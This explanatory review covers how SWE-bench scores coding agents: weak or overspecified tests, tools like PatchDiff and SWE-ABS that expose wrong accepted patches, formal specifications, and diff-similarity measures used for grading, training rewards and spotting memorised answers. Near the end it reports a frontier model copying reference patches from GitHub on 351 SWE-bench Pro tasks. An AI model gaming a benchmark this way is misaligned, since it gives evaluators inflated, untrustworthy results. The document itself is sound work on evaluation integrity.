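The share of tasks judged faulty also depends on the definition used, most clearly among the hardest Verified tasks. Brand and Denain found 35% of their unsolved tasks invalid. Wang and colleagues found 41% misaligned among the 34 that none of 131 agents had ever solved, and Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85% of those that no top-30 submission solved. These groups are not identical, but they are similar enough that most of the difference must come from what the reviewers were looking for. Wang and colleagues checked whether the issue and the pull request disagreed, and they recorded only one task in all of Verified whose tests demand an unspecified literal. A test can require an arbitrary value even when the issue and the pull request agree about the bug, as in django-16667. Brand and Denain asked whether a task was valid, whereas Aggarwal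 and Hu asked whether at least one reasonable fix would fail, which is a much easier condition to meet.

The better estimate of how many Verified tasks have tests that could reject a correct patch is 23%, but this overstates how often they do, because agents often make the same choice as the reference patch through convention, luck or memory. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers who were asked about failed patches found a valid one on only 1 of 27 issues, though the sample was small and they were applying the stricter standard of what they would merge. How many tasks an agent loses to the tests depends on how often it departs from the original programmer on points the specification leaves open, so two agents with the same score may have lost different amounts. Aggarwal and Hu's upper limits vary in this way, from 33 tasks for the submission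 that would gain least to 60 for the one that would gain most.

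## Wrong patches that the tests accept

Whoever writes a pull request tests for mistakes that seem likely in that fix. Someone who fixes the same issue in another way can make different mistakes, which those tests may miss. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The issue, seaborn-3010, asks for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. An agent built by IBM removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. The pull request's test uses data with missing values in both inputs, and the two lists came out the same length, so the patch passed. When only x has a missing value, which is the kind of data the issue was about, the patched function raises an error. The reference patch has no length check, so its writer had no reason to test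 for this.

Tests miss mistakes in two ways, which *SWE-ABS* calls coverage gaps and semantic blind spots. A coverage gap means that no test runs the faulty lines, and a tool can find it by recording which lines the tests execute. In a semantic blind spot, a test runs the faulty lines but checks only results that happen to be right, so to find it someone has to think of an input that produces a wrong result.

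### Tests that exist but never run

SWE-bench makes the problem worse by running only the test files that the pull request touched, whereas a maintainer would normally run all of the project's tests before merging. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) measured the effect in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They ran every test file in each repository on the 877 patches with which three agents had passed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the reference patch passed. They ignored tests of coding style, such as a check for trailing spaces. To exclude flaky tests, whose results vary between runs on the same code, they reran the reference patch 20 times on each test that had counted against an agent's patch.

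| Agent | Resolved | Passing patches that fail another developer test | Resolved without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 26 of 311 | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 23 of 301 | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 19 of 265 | 49.2% |

Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed. One was CodeStory's patch for django-13279, where the issue asks Django to write login session data in its older format when a setting selects the older hashing method. The patch passed the pull request's test files, but a test elsewhere in the repository failed because the function that reads the older format could not read what the patched code had written.

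This flaw is easy to repair. Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks run all developer tests by default and exclude only those unrelated to how the program works. But benchmarks need new tests to find the wrong patches that pass every developer test.

### How PatchDiff compares two patches

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same input and looks for different results. Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff that does this with a candidate patch and the reference patch. If the reference patch is right, any wrong candidate must behave differently from it on some input, so a search for differences is a way of searching for errors. The tool works as follows:

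1. It sets aside candidates that are identical to the reference patch apart from comments.
2. It marks every function that either patch changes, runs all the test files, and records each chain of calls that leads from a test to a marked function. The first function in the chain that lies outside the test files becomes a target. Developers already test such a function directly, so they presumably have expectations about what it does.
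3. It keeps at most ten targets, preferring those with the fewest calls between the target and the changed code.
4. For each target, it gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches, the relevant code, and an example chain of calls under each patch. The model first reasons about how the patches affect the target, then writes a test file meant to pass under one patch and fail under the other. It makes ten attempts.
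5. If an attempt doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail under both, the model sees the results and corrects the tests so that they pass with the reference patch. It gets two rounds of this.
6. The tool discards tests that reach the changed code by any route other than a target function. It runs the remaining tests 20 times under each patch, and keeps a test only if it passes every time under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

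PatchDiff found a test that distinguished the patch from the reference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Of these 260, 215 had passed all the developer tests. On the 133 patches where two general-purpose test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, could be tried, they found no such tests, while PatchDiff found them for 56. This is limited evidence about the quality of the tests, because Pynguin crashed on most of the patches and CoverUp produced tests for only 40.

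The 29.6% figure probably undercounts the patches that behave differently, because PatchDiff can miss differences. Its model was small and cheap even by 2025 standards, and it looked at no more than ten functions per patch.

### What the differences were

Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They broke each patch into its separate changes to the program's behaviour, matched these against those in the reference patch, and identified the one that caused the new test to come out differently.

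| Source of the difference | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both patches change the same behaviour in different ways | 36 (46.8%) | sympy-23262: the two patches add a comma to a printed tuple under different conditions |
| The candidate changes something that the reference leaves alone | 21 (27.3%) | sympy-14711: the candidate adds special handling of the input 0 |
| The patches have no change in common | 16 (20.8%) | django-12858: one changes a class, the other the condition for reporting an error |
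| The reference changes something that the candidate leaves alone | 4 (5.2%) | matplotlib-22719: the candidate removes an unwanted warning from one function but not from a second |

The agents more often did too much than too little. In 13 of the 21 patches that did too much, the agent covered more situations than the reference patch does, for example by handling a special input or adding a safety check. In the other eight, it changed logic that the reference patch leaves unchanged.

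The first example in the table shows that the reference patch can be worse than the candidate. When SymPy generated Python code, it printed a one-element tuple as `(1)`, which Python reads as a plain number, instead of `(1,)`. The candidate adds the comma only when the tuple has one element. The reference patch adds it to every tuple, which is harmless for longer tuples but turns an empty one into `(,)`, which is a syntax error. A differential test with an empty tuple would flag the candidate even though its output is correct.

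### Different from the reference, but not always wrong

In sympy-22714, the candidate patch is at fault. When SymPy was set to leave expressions unevaluated, users could not create the ordinary point (1, 2) because SymPy rejected its coordinates as imaginary. SymPy checks each coordinate with `im`, which extracts the imaginary part. With evaluation off, `im` returns an unevaluated expression instead of zero, and Python treats that expression as true, so every point appears to have an imaginary part. The reference patch explicitly checks whether the imaginary part is nonzero, while CodeStory's patch skips the check when evaluation is off.

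The reference patch and CodeStory's patch both create the point (1, 2), and the benchmark's tests accept both. PatchDiff's model wrote a test that tries `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit. The reference patch refuses to create this point, as it should, but CodeStory's patch creates it. To see this from the two diffs, a reader would have to know what `im` returns when evaluation is off. The test makes the fault obvious, and anyone can reuse it on another agent's patch.

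Wang and colleagues judged each of the 77 patches in this way, using the issue, the repository, the reference patch, and both kinds of test:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 (28.6%) |
| Correct | 4 (5.2%) |
| Uncertain | 51 (66.2%) |

Half of the wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something else, as in sympy-22714. Six were partial fixes, three contained an unrelated harmful change, and two had plain coding errors. One of these two, for sympy-20801, tries to catch an error type that the file neither defines nor imports, but no benchmark test reaches that line. Eleven of the 22 also failed when the team ran all the developer tests, and only PatchDiff found the other eleven. Two of the correct patches differed from the reference only because it included a change irrelevant to the issue. For the other two, PatchDiff had used inputs that the program was never meant to accept.

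The uncertain cases are the largest group, and reading them more carefully would not settle most of them. In matplotlib-25311, a user could not save a figure to disk because it held a link to the window displaying it, and Python cannot store that link. CodeStory's patch drops the link when saving and leaves it empty after loading, which is a common way to handle such objects. With the reference patch, the link works again after loading. Nothing in the issue shows which behavior the user needs. A maintainer might object to the empty link, but an agent that had only the issue could not have known that.

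Wang and colleagues use these figures to estimate how many passing patches are wrong. If 28.6% of the 260 differing patches are wrong, that makes about 74. Another 23 patches failed the full developer suite although PatchDiff found no difference, which brings the total to 97 of 877, or 11%. The agents' scores would then be about six percentage points too high. This estimate counts every uncertain patch as correct. Counting them all as wrong would raise the share to about 31%. Most of the uncertainty about how often SWE-bench Verified accepts a wrong patch therefore comes from details missing from the issues, and some comes from the small sample.

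Older work on Java programs also found that a patch can differ from the reference and still be correct. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which generated tests exposed differences in 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Ten of those labels turned out to be wrong. The other six differences were false alarms, some because the tests used inputs the program did not have to handle. Even people who see the whole patch often disagree about whether it is correct. In another study Wu and colleagues cite, 35 professional developers gave five independent judgments on each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on 118 (62%).

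SWE-Bench+, a 2024 study and the first widely read audit of SWE-bench's passing patches, ran into the same difficulty. Its reviewers compared patches from one early agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, with the reference patches by hand. They called 31% of the passing patches suspicious because of weak tests, and a later version of the paper lowered this to 25%. Programmers who read the paper found that one of the errors it reported was not an error. The agent had reversed a dictionary's keys where the human had reversed the dictionary itself, and both give the same result in Python.

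SWE-Bench+ also claimed that about a third of the successful patches came from issues whose text or comments gave away the solution. Critics replied that the stored comments are not part of the task and that the leaderboard's rules forbid their use. They are right about tasks where the solution appears only in those comments, but some issue texts do contain the fix, including one of the paper's own examples from SymPy. The one-third figure counts both cases, so it overestimates how many answers were leaked. The reported fall in the agent's score from 12.5% to about 4% depends on that figure and is overstated for the same reason.

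### Adding tests to the benchmark

To catch more wrong patches, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write new tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench meant to be cheaper to run. GPT-4o was given the issue, the code and the pull request's tests, and chose step by step which file, function and lines to extend. The researchers ran the new tests on the reference patch and on the agents' patches that had passed the original tests. Where the results differed, two of them decided whether the original tests had been inadequate. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests across the two benchmarks, which share some tasks. On the 26 in Verified, the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests.

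That work identified 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had accepted, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified. Many were accepted because of errors in the program that reads the test log, not because tests were missing. The program was written for results printed on one line, but some Django tests print theirs over two. For one test in django-13710, it recorded the description printed underneath, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Such errors affected the test lists of 271 Verified tasks, and correcting them alone overturned 79 verdicts in Verified and 64 in Lite. After the missing tests were added and the log errors corrected, the two leading agents on Verified, which had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%.

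In the first stage of *SWE-ABS*, GPT-5 writes tests from the issue, the pull request's tests and the reference patch, which the earlier work did not use. GPT-5 then reviews its tests and loosens any that require details only the reference patch would satisfy, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, the system finds which lines in the same function or class affect the changed code or depend on it. If the tests don't run all of those lines, GPT-5 writes more.

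In the second stage, a model looks for gaps in the pull request's tests by altering the reference patch to make it subtly wrong while still passing them. Three models vote on whether the altered patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference. If it does and the current tests accept it, the model writes a test to reject it. If the altered patch is equivalent to the reference but the tests reject it, the model loosens the tests.

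One altered patch is for astropy-14365. Astropy reads a data format in which the word `NO` marks a missing value, and according to the issue, it should accept lower case as well as upper case. The altered patch accepts `NO` and `no` but not `No`. It passes the pull request's tests because they contain only the first two spellings. An agent could easily make the same mistake, and a test with `No` catches it.

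The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches with which the top 30 agents had passed Verified tasks. The tests written for *UTBoost* rejected 105 of the same patches. At least one patch failed on 251 of the 500 tasks. All 30 agents changed rank. The leading agent, TRAE, fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth, while the second-place agent fell by only 12 points and took the lead. Most of the effect came from asking the model for more tests, since its first drafts caught patches on 190 tasks. Measuring coverage raised this to 198, and using deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251.

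SWE-bench Pro's tasks are harder than Verified's, but its tests are evidently no more thorough. On 150 of its tasks that at least one agent had passed, the new tests rejected patches on 97 and lowered the average score by 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

Some of the rejected patches are plainly wrong. In sphinx-8265, which concerns how the documentation tool Sphinx prints Python expressions, an agent's patch printed `A[()]` as `A[]`, which is not valid Python. Other rejections are debatable. In django-10973, Django has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agents' patches do not, and they all fail the new test, which uses a number as the password. A number in a settings file would crash those patches, but passwords are normally text already, and people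 can disagree about whether the issue requires a patch to handle numbers.

The study classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. The rest had mismatched types, mishandled limits, off-by-one counts, or other errors. The study had no category for patches that were correct or whose correctness nobody could determine. In Wang and colleagues' sample, nobody could determine the correctness of two-thirds of the patches that a generated test had distinguished from the reference. The samples differ, and the new tests in *SWE-ABS* had been through more filters, but the 19.8% is still better read as the share of patches that a stricter suite rejects than as the share that is wrong.

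### New tests tied to the old answer

A generated test needs an expected result, which is easiest to get from the reference patch. The test can then require behavior that the reference patch has only by accident. The review step in *SWE-ABS* was supposed to prevent this, but the team still had to correct the new tests for 53 tasks.

The published example is pytest-7205. Pytest, a tool for running tests, crashed under a strict Python setting when printing a parameter of raw bytes. The reference patch prints the parameter through an existing helper function and limits the output to 42 characters. The helper's default limit is 240, and the issue does not require a limit. A generated test checked that the output did not exceed 42 characters, so it would have failed any patch that fixed the crash but kept the default limit.

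The results above come from the corrected tests. Excluding the 53 tasks whose generated tests needed correction lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, and the average drop in score from 14.6 to 11.2 points. Those tasks therefore account for nearly a quarter of the rejections. The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks that had bad tests, and that it does not measure how many correct patches the tests would reject.

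A team that adds tests to catch wrong patches has to check separately that correct ones still pass, and that check is hard to automate. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, SWEPatchTest, runs generated tests against patches already labelled correct or incorrect. The best system wrote tests that failed on the unfixed code and passed with the reference patch on 59% of the tasks, but its tests also classified every sampled patch correctly on only 9%. The labels came from the original benchmarks' tests, so they include any errors those tests made.

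Tests written from the issue alone can avoid copying the reference patch, but they are weaker. Wu and colleagues also report an experiment in which a system wrote tests for 449 Verified tasks before any fix existed. Among the patches that passed these tests, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's hidden tests. When the models could revise their patches against the generated tests, more patches passed, but the shares of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose to 26% and 36%.

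### Checking against a formal specification

Even a large test suite checks only particular inputs. A formal specification states, in a language that a computer can check, what must be true of the result for every permitted input. A program called a verifier checks a proof that the code meets the specification. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) used language models to produce formal specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

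In matplotlib-24177, the axis of a histogram did not extend far enough to show the whole plot. The formal specification requires the frame to contain every point of the drawn shape, and each side of the frame to touch at least one of them. This rules out a frame that is too small or too large for any histogram, whereas a test would check the frame of one or two examples.

A model builds such a task from the issue, the reference patch, the unfixed code and the hidden tests. It writes the specification and translates the relevant code into a language that the verifier can handle. The fixed version must satisfy the specification, and the unfixed version must not. The fix usually calls many existing functions, and proving things about all of them would take too long, so the model states its assumptions about each one and tests them on random inputs. Other models then look for wrong code that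 would satisfy the specification and for correct behaviour that would violate it.

In Ma and colleagues' baseline run, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. For each passing patch, an auditor model then tried to write a test that the patch failed and the reference patch passed. The audit lowered the score to 58.2%. The paper reports that 26.8% of passing patches were overturned, but 26.8 is the difference between the two scores, which makes it a share of all tasks. The share of passing patches overturned is 31.5%. Like PatchDiff's 29.6%, this figure counts differences from the reference patch, an unknown number of which are harmless.

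When the agent received the formal specification along with the issue, it passed the hidden tests on 94% to 96% of the tasks, depending on the verifier. Also requiring a proof lowered that rate by less than one point on average. With a specification in structured English, the agent passed the tests on 97.8% of the tasks, but only 80.0% passed the audit. Ma and colleagues conclude that only a formal specification makes up for what the tests miss. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two groups were checked differently. A proof shows that the code meets the specification, while the auditor looked for any input on which the patch and the reference differ. A patch can meet a specification and still differ from the reference wherever the specification leaves a choice open.

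If the specification is right and the verified code matches the patch, proof prevents a wrong patch from being accepted just because nobody tested the input that reveals the mistake. But the verifier checks a translation of the agent's Python code, so whether the two match still depends on the judgment of three auditing models.

A specification derived from one human change also inherits that change's arbitrary details. Ma and colleagues designed their specifications so that any patch satisfying one will pass the hidden tests. For django-16667, a specification can guarantee a pass only by requiring the string `"0-0-0"`, and it would then reject the thirteen patches that used Django's existing fallback, as the test did. An agent that sees the specification can comply with such details, which may explain part of the rise from 85% to about 95%, much as the added requirements in SWE-bench Pro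 raised scores there. The team screened out specifications that revealed more about the fix than the issue did, but acknowledges that a few remain. The specification also shows which functions need changing, and the agent scored 88.2% when given that information alone.

The method cannot specify some changes. When the team extended it to the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, 22 tasks failed with every verifier, mostly because the reference patch only renames or moves code without changing the results.

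The specifications in these experiments also relied on a known answer. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to write its own specifications from the issue and the repository, it resolved no more tasks than it did unaided, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. The most common fault, in 42.5% of them, was that they covered only some of the behaviour the issue required. Code can satisfy such a specification without fixing the issue, just as it can pass a weak test.

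## Measuring how closely a diff resembles the reference

A diff's similarity to the reference is much easier to compute than a test result because nobody has to set up the project and run its tests. It is a poor guide to whether a patch works, but researchers have found it useful for training agents and spotting copied answers.

### The measures, from strict to loose

**Exact match** asks whether the candidate makes the same edit as the reference. Comparing the two patch files as plain text would fail because they also contain metadata. The SWE-bench team therefore splits the reference into hunks, which are blocks of neighbouring changes together with the unchanged lines around them. Its script drops added comment lines, ignores files that the reference does not edit, and looks for each reference hunk in the candidate. With *p* for the candidate patch and *r* for the reference patch:

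```
exact(p, r) = 1   if every hunk of r appears verbatim in p
exact(p, r) = 0   otherwise
```

One extra line inside a hunk is enough to make the result 0.

**Syntax-tree match** ignores differences in layout. A parser turns code into a tree in which, for example, an `if` statement is a node with its condition and body beneath it. The tree leaves out spacing and comments, but it still changes when a variable is renamed.

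```
tree(p, r) = 1   if the code has the same syntax tree after p as after r
tree(p, r) = 0   otherwise
```

**Line recall**, as Gerek and colleagues define it, gives partial credit. It considers only the lines that each patch adds to Python source files, because two patches that edit the same place will remove the same lines whatever they put there instead. The program deletes all whitespace from each added line and discards lines of three characters or fewer, such as lone brackets. If A(r) and A(p) are the sets of lines that remain:

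```
line recall = |A(r) ∩ A(p)| / |A(r)|
```

**Token-trigram recall**, from the same paper, also tolerates renaming. It splits each added line into tokens, such as names, numbers and operators. Most names become `ID`, numbers become `NUM` and text strings become `STR`, while keywords, built-in names and anything after a dot stay as they are. The program then counts every run of three tokens within a line. If n(g) is the number of times a run *g* occurs in a patch:

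```
token recall = Σ min(n_r(g), n_p(g)) / Σ n_r(g)     (summing over all runs g)
```

A copy of the reference with new variable names scores near 1 on this measure and near 0 on line recall. Both measures ignore additional lines, so a patch that repeats the reference and adds a hundred other lines still scores 1 on both.

**The sequence-matching ratio** comes from `difflib.SequenceMatcher` in Python's standard library, which can compare any two texts. It finds the longest block of characters they share, then searches the text before and after that block in the same way until nothing more matches. If M is the number of characters in the shared blocks and T is the combined length of the two texts:

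```
ratio = 2M / T
```

Identical texts score 1. Unlike the two recall measures, the ratio falls when the candidate contains extra text, because T grows and M does not.

**CodeBLEU** builds on BLEU, a measure from machine translation that calculates what share of the candidate's short token sequences also occur in the reference. It adds three terms and takes a weighted sum:

```
CodeBLEU = α·BLEU(r, p) + β·BLEU_w(r, p) + γ·Match_ast(r, p) + δ·Match_df(r, p)
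```

BLEU_w gives keywords more weight than other tokens. Match_ast is the share of the candidate's syntax subtrees that also occur in the reference. Match_df is the same share for data-flow edges, which link the place where a variable gets its value to the places that use it.

CodeBLEU was designed for pieces of code, not diffs, so it treats an added line and a removed line alike. **DiffBLEU**, which Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, developed for security fixes in C and C++, corrects this:

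```
DiffBLEU = 0.3·BLEU(Δr, Δp) + 0.3·BLEU_w(Δr, Δp)
         + 0.2·Match_ast(Cr, Cp) + 0.2·Match_df(Cr, Cp)
```

Δ stands for the changed lines and C for the code around them. The program strips comments and replaces literal values with placeholders, and it never matches a token in an added line with the same token in a removed line. C includes only the surrounding code that affects the change through control flow or data, because a whole function or file is mostly unchanged code and would make any two patches look alike.

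### Two patches scored by hand

In django-16667, the date widget with the oversized year, the reference patch adds two lines: `except OverflowError:` and `return "0-0-0"`. Most systems instead widened the existing handler, which adds the single line `except (ValueError, OverflowError):`. Neither reference line is in their patch, so its line recall is 0 of 2. Its token recall is also 0. The `return` line has only two tokens, too few for a run of three, and the other line's only run, `except` `OverflowError` `:`, is missing from the wider handler because those tokens are not adjacent there. With indentation removed, the changed lines of the two patches total 94 characters and share blocks totalling 22, so the sequence-matching ratio is 2 × 22/94, or 0.47.

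A small change to another reference patch gives the opposite result. When a Django query groups rows, the columns in a model's default sort order used to end up in the grouping too, and django-14122 asks for them to be left out. The existing code has a three-line loop that adds the sort columns to the grouping. The reference patch puts that loop under a new condition:

```python
if not self._meta_ordering:
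```

The attribute `_meta_ordering` shows that the sort order came from the model's defaults. The diff has four added lines because the three lines of the loop are indented further and so count as new. Suppose a candidate copies all four but leaves out the `not` in the condition. The loop then runs only for default sort orders, so the reported bug remains. Columns that a programmer has explicitly sorted by also disappear from the grouping, which is a new bug. But three of the four lines match the reference, as do 23 of the 25 token runs.

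| Measure | Wider handler in django-16667 (stops the crash) | Missing `not` in django-14122 (fixes nothing) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Syntax-tree match | 0 | 0 |
| Line recall | 0 | 0.75 |
| Token-trigram recall | 0 | 0.92 |
| Sequence-matching ratio | 0.47 | 0.99 |

No cutoff on any of the three graded measures would accept the wider handler and reject the broken copy. Exact match and syntax-tree match reject both. CodeBLEU and DiffBLEU take more of the code into account, but the missing `not` is still one token among dozens, even if BLEU_w gives it some extra weight as a keyword. Shen and colleagues say that a high DiffBLEU score does not necessarily mean a patch is correct.

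These scores all measure how much of one programmer's edit a candidate repeats by adding up many small agreements, but a program's behaviour can depend on a single token. Similarity grading also worsens the main fault of overspecified tests, which is that they enforce the reference author's arbitrary choices. A test does this only where an assertion checks those choices, whereas a similarity score counts all of them.

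### How often accepted patches differ from the reference

Correct patches often look different from the reference, so a similarity grader can fail them. In November 2025, the SWE-bench team ran its exact-match script on every leaderboard submission. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% of a submission's patches matched the reference, or about 34 of 500. Apart from one faulty upload, the highest rate was 13%. The top score by tests had reached 76.8% two months earlier, so exact-match grading would have failed most of the leading systems' patches that passed the tests.

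The looser measures also find large differences. Gerek and colleagues compared the resolved patches of fifteen systems on Verified with the reference patches. They counted a patch as written differently if its recall was below 0.5, which was true of 62% of the patches by line recall and 38% by token recall. The two measures agreed on 73% of the patches. Nearly all the disagreements were renamed or lightly rewritten copies, which line recall counts as different and token recall does not, so 38% is the better estimate of how many patches differ in form. It may still underestimate how many are different solutions, because the median reference patch in Verified changes only seven lines, and two fixes that short will share some tokens even if they solve the problem differently.

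*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) classifies patches using categories from research on duplicated code. A type 1 clone differs from the original only in layout or comments, a type 2 clone may also differ in names, literal values or types, and a type 3 clone has some statements added, removed or changed. Claude Sonnet 4 sorted about 1,500 resolved patches from five agents into these types, and its labels agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 50 pairs. Depending on the agent and its model, 6.5% to 27.1% of the resolved patches were type 1 clones, and 43% to 68% were not clones of any of the three types.

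Agentless and AutoCodeRover are agents that follow a fixed sequence of steps. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about half their patches were type 1 or 2 clones of the reference on tasks that developers expected to take less than 15 minutes, but non-clones were much more common on harder tasks. Agents that choose their own steps produced patches that differed more from the reference. The median OpenHands patch was more than 1,500 single-character edits away from it, compared with about 300 for Agentless. Some of that distance comes from longer patches, not from a different idea for the fix. The models in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are also old by now.

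Some of these patches must be wrong and have passed only because the tests were weak, but the PatchDiff-based estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong is too low to explain most of the differences. Older evidence from Java avoids this problem because people had checked the patches. In *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019) collected 177 patches, generated by ten repair tools, that the tools' makers had judged correct. Groups of three students rechecked nearly all of them, and the researchers removed those that a majority rejected.

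| Compared with the developer's patch | Patches |
|---|---|
| Same place, same change | 132 |
| Same place, different change | 33 |
| Different place, same change | 2 |
| Different place, different change | 10 |

Forty-five of the 177 correct patches (25%) differed from the developer's. For one bug in the Closure compiler, the developer deleted an `if` block, while a repair tool kept it and gave it a condition that could never be true. For a bug in a charting library, the tool's edit was in a different function, 430 lines away from the developer's, and had the same effect. Patches that differed in both place and content were more common for bugs with long developer fixes. Those fixes averaged 5.7 lines, compared with 2.3 lines for bugs where the tool reproduced the developer's patch.

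Wu and colleagues cite the 45 patches as evidence against judging correctness by textual matching. The case against it is probably stronger than those patches show, because the tools' makers and the students called a patch correct only if it was equivalent to the developer's. A correct patch with slightly different behaviour, like the wider handler in django-16667, would not have been among the 177. The tools also made small edits to short pieces of code, which left less room for variety than an agent has.

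### A cheap reward for training

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each of a model's attempts at a task. Running tests provides one, but only for repositories that somebody has set up to run. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used the sequence-matching ratio instead, which gave them a pool of about 11 million merged pull requests to choose from. They selected those that fixed a reported bug and left out all the repositories that SWE-bench uses. For each one, the model saw the issue and the full text of the relevant files, and proposed an edit. The reward was:

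```
reward = -1       if the answer is not in the required format
reward = 2M / T   otherwise, comparing the candidate patch with the reference patch
```

The model made sixteen attempts at each issue, and the training algorithm compared each attempt's reward with those of the other fifteen.

The resulting model, based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, which Wei and colleagues described as the best published result for a model with under 100 billion parameters. The similarity reward accounts for only part of this score, because the system also generated 500 candidate patches per issue and used tests it had written itself to help choose one. With 20 candidates, it solved 33.6%.

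In a simpler experiment that isolates the effect of training, each model received the files that needed editing and produced one patch per issue. The model rewarded for similarity solved 34.8% of the issues. The same base model, trained to imitate worked solutions derived from the same pull requests, solved 29.6%. The original Llama solved 5.4%, mainly because only 12.2% of its answers were in a usable format. The gap of about five points between the two trained models is therefore better evidence of the reward's effect than their lead over the original.

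Wei and colleagues also tried exact match as the reward. The average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, because the model hardly ever reproduced a human patch exactly. It had few successes to learn from, and it repaired fewer issues than the model trained on the graded ratio.

The ratio can serve as a reward even though it fails as a grader, because a grader has to be right about each patch and a reward only has to be right on average. Among sixteen attempts at an issue, those that resemble the human fix are presumably correct more often than those that don't, and training averages over many issues. Individual mistakes still harm training, though. On the scores worked out above, the wider handler would get a reward of 0.47 and the copy with the missing `not` would get 0.99. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage a model from exploring solutions that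 work equally well but look different, and they planned to add execution.

Others have mostly done the same. *SWE-Master* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if the issue is resolved and 0 if it isn't. According to *SWE-RM* (2025), the developers of Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 used test results in training. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a successor to *SWE-RL* by the same lead author, also dropped the comparison with a human patch. A model plants bugs in a repository and tries to repair them, and tests check whether each repair worked. This training raised the model's scores by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro.

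As *SWE-RM* points out, test results cannot separate two attempts with the same outcome. If all sixteen attempts at a hard issue fail, each gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the comparison, whereas a similarity score would still rank them. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends relying mainly on tests wherever they can run and adding similarity when successes are rare. Where nothing can run, it accepts similarity as a substitute but warns against treating the score as evidence of correctness.

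*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also trains without tests, arguing that the burden of running so many test environments had limited earlier work to about 10,000 training tasks. It still compares the candidate patch with the reference, but a language model judges whether the two mean the same thing, and the reward is the probability that the judge assigns to "yes". This stage of training raised three models' scores on Verified by 3.5 to 5.6 points.

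### A sign of memorised answers

An agent that reproduces a human patch in detail may have seen that patch before. Similarity scores are better suited to checking for this than to grading, because the check depends on how closely the two patches match.

The SWE-bench team wrote a script to measure how many of a submission's patches exactly match the reference. The typical rate was 6.7%, which did not worry the team, but it decided to ask for an explanation of any future submission above 20%. Only one submission stood out, from a 2024 agent called Honeycomb, with 78.7% of its patches matching. That was far higher than the share of tasks it had resolved, even though a copy of the reference patch should pass the tests. The uploaded file held 2,236 patches instead of 500, and only 16 of the 500 that counted matched. The extra patches, which the benchmark had never graded, had probably included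 reference patches by accident.

A 20% limit catches large-scale copying, and would have caught the frontier model that copied reference patches from GitHub on 351 of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks. But it would miss a system that has memorized one answer in ten, or one that reproduces memorized fixes with different variable names.

Graded scores can detect these subtler cases, but they are harder to interpret. Gerek and colleagues averaged line recall over each system's resolved patches. Thirteen of their fifteen systems scored between 0.26 and 0.38. The system built on Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.51, and a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on SWE-bench-style data averaged 0.78. Such a high average from so small a model raises the suspicion that it memorized the patches, but fine-tuning could also have trained it to write like these projects' maintainers. A system that solves mostly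 easy tasks will also resemble the reference more often, as Ceka and colleagues' results suggest. Gerek and colleagues do not claim that either system recalled the patches from memory.

Shen and colleagues tested their measure, DiffBLEU, the most thoroughly. They had a model write patches for 100 known vulnerabilities, and three security researchers judged whether each patch was substantially similar to the developer's. Shen and colleagues used these judgments to set a cutoff of 0.75. Matching the developer's changed lines perfectly contributes only 0.6 to the score, so a patch also needs some agreement in the surrounding code to pass. On a second set of 100, the researchers had judged every patch above the cutoff to be similar, but only 1.1% of those below it. DiffBLEU separated similar patches from dissimilar ones better than exact match or CodeBLEU did.

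They then applied the cutoff to SEC-bench, a set of 300 vulnerabilities in public C and C++ projects. Each model worked first on its own, with only the vulnerable code in front of it, and then as an agent with access to the whole repository:

| Model | Above 0.75 on its own | Above 0.75 as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

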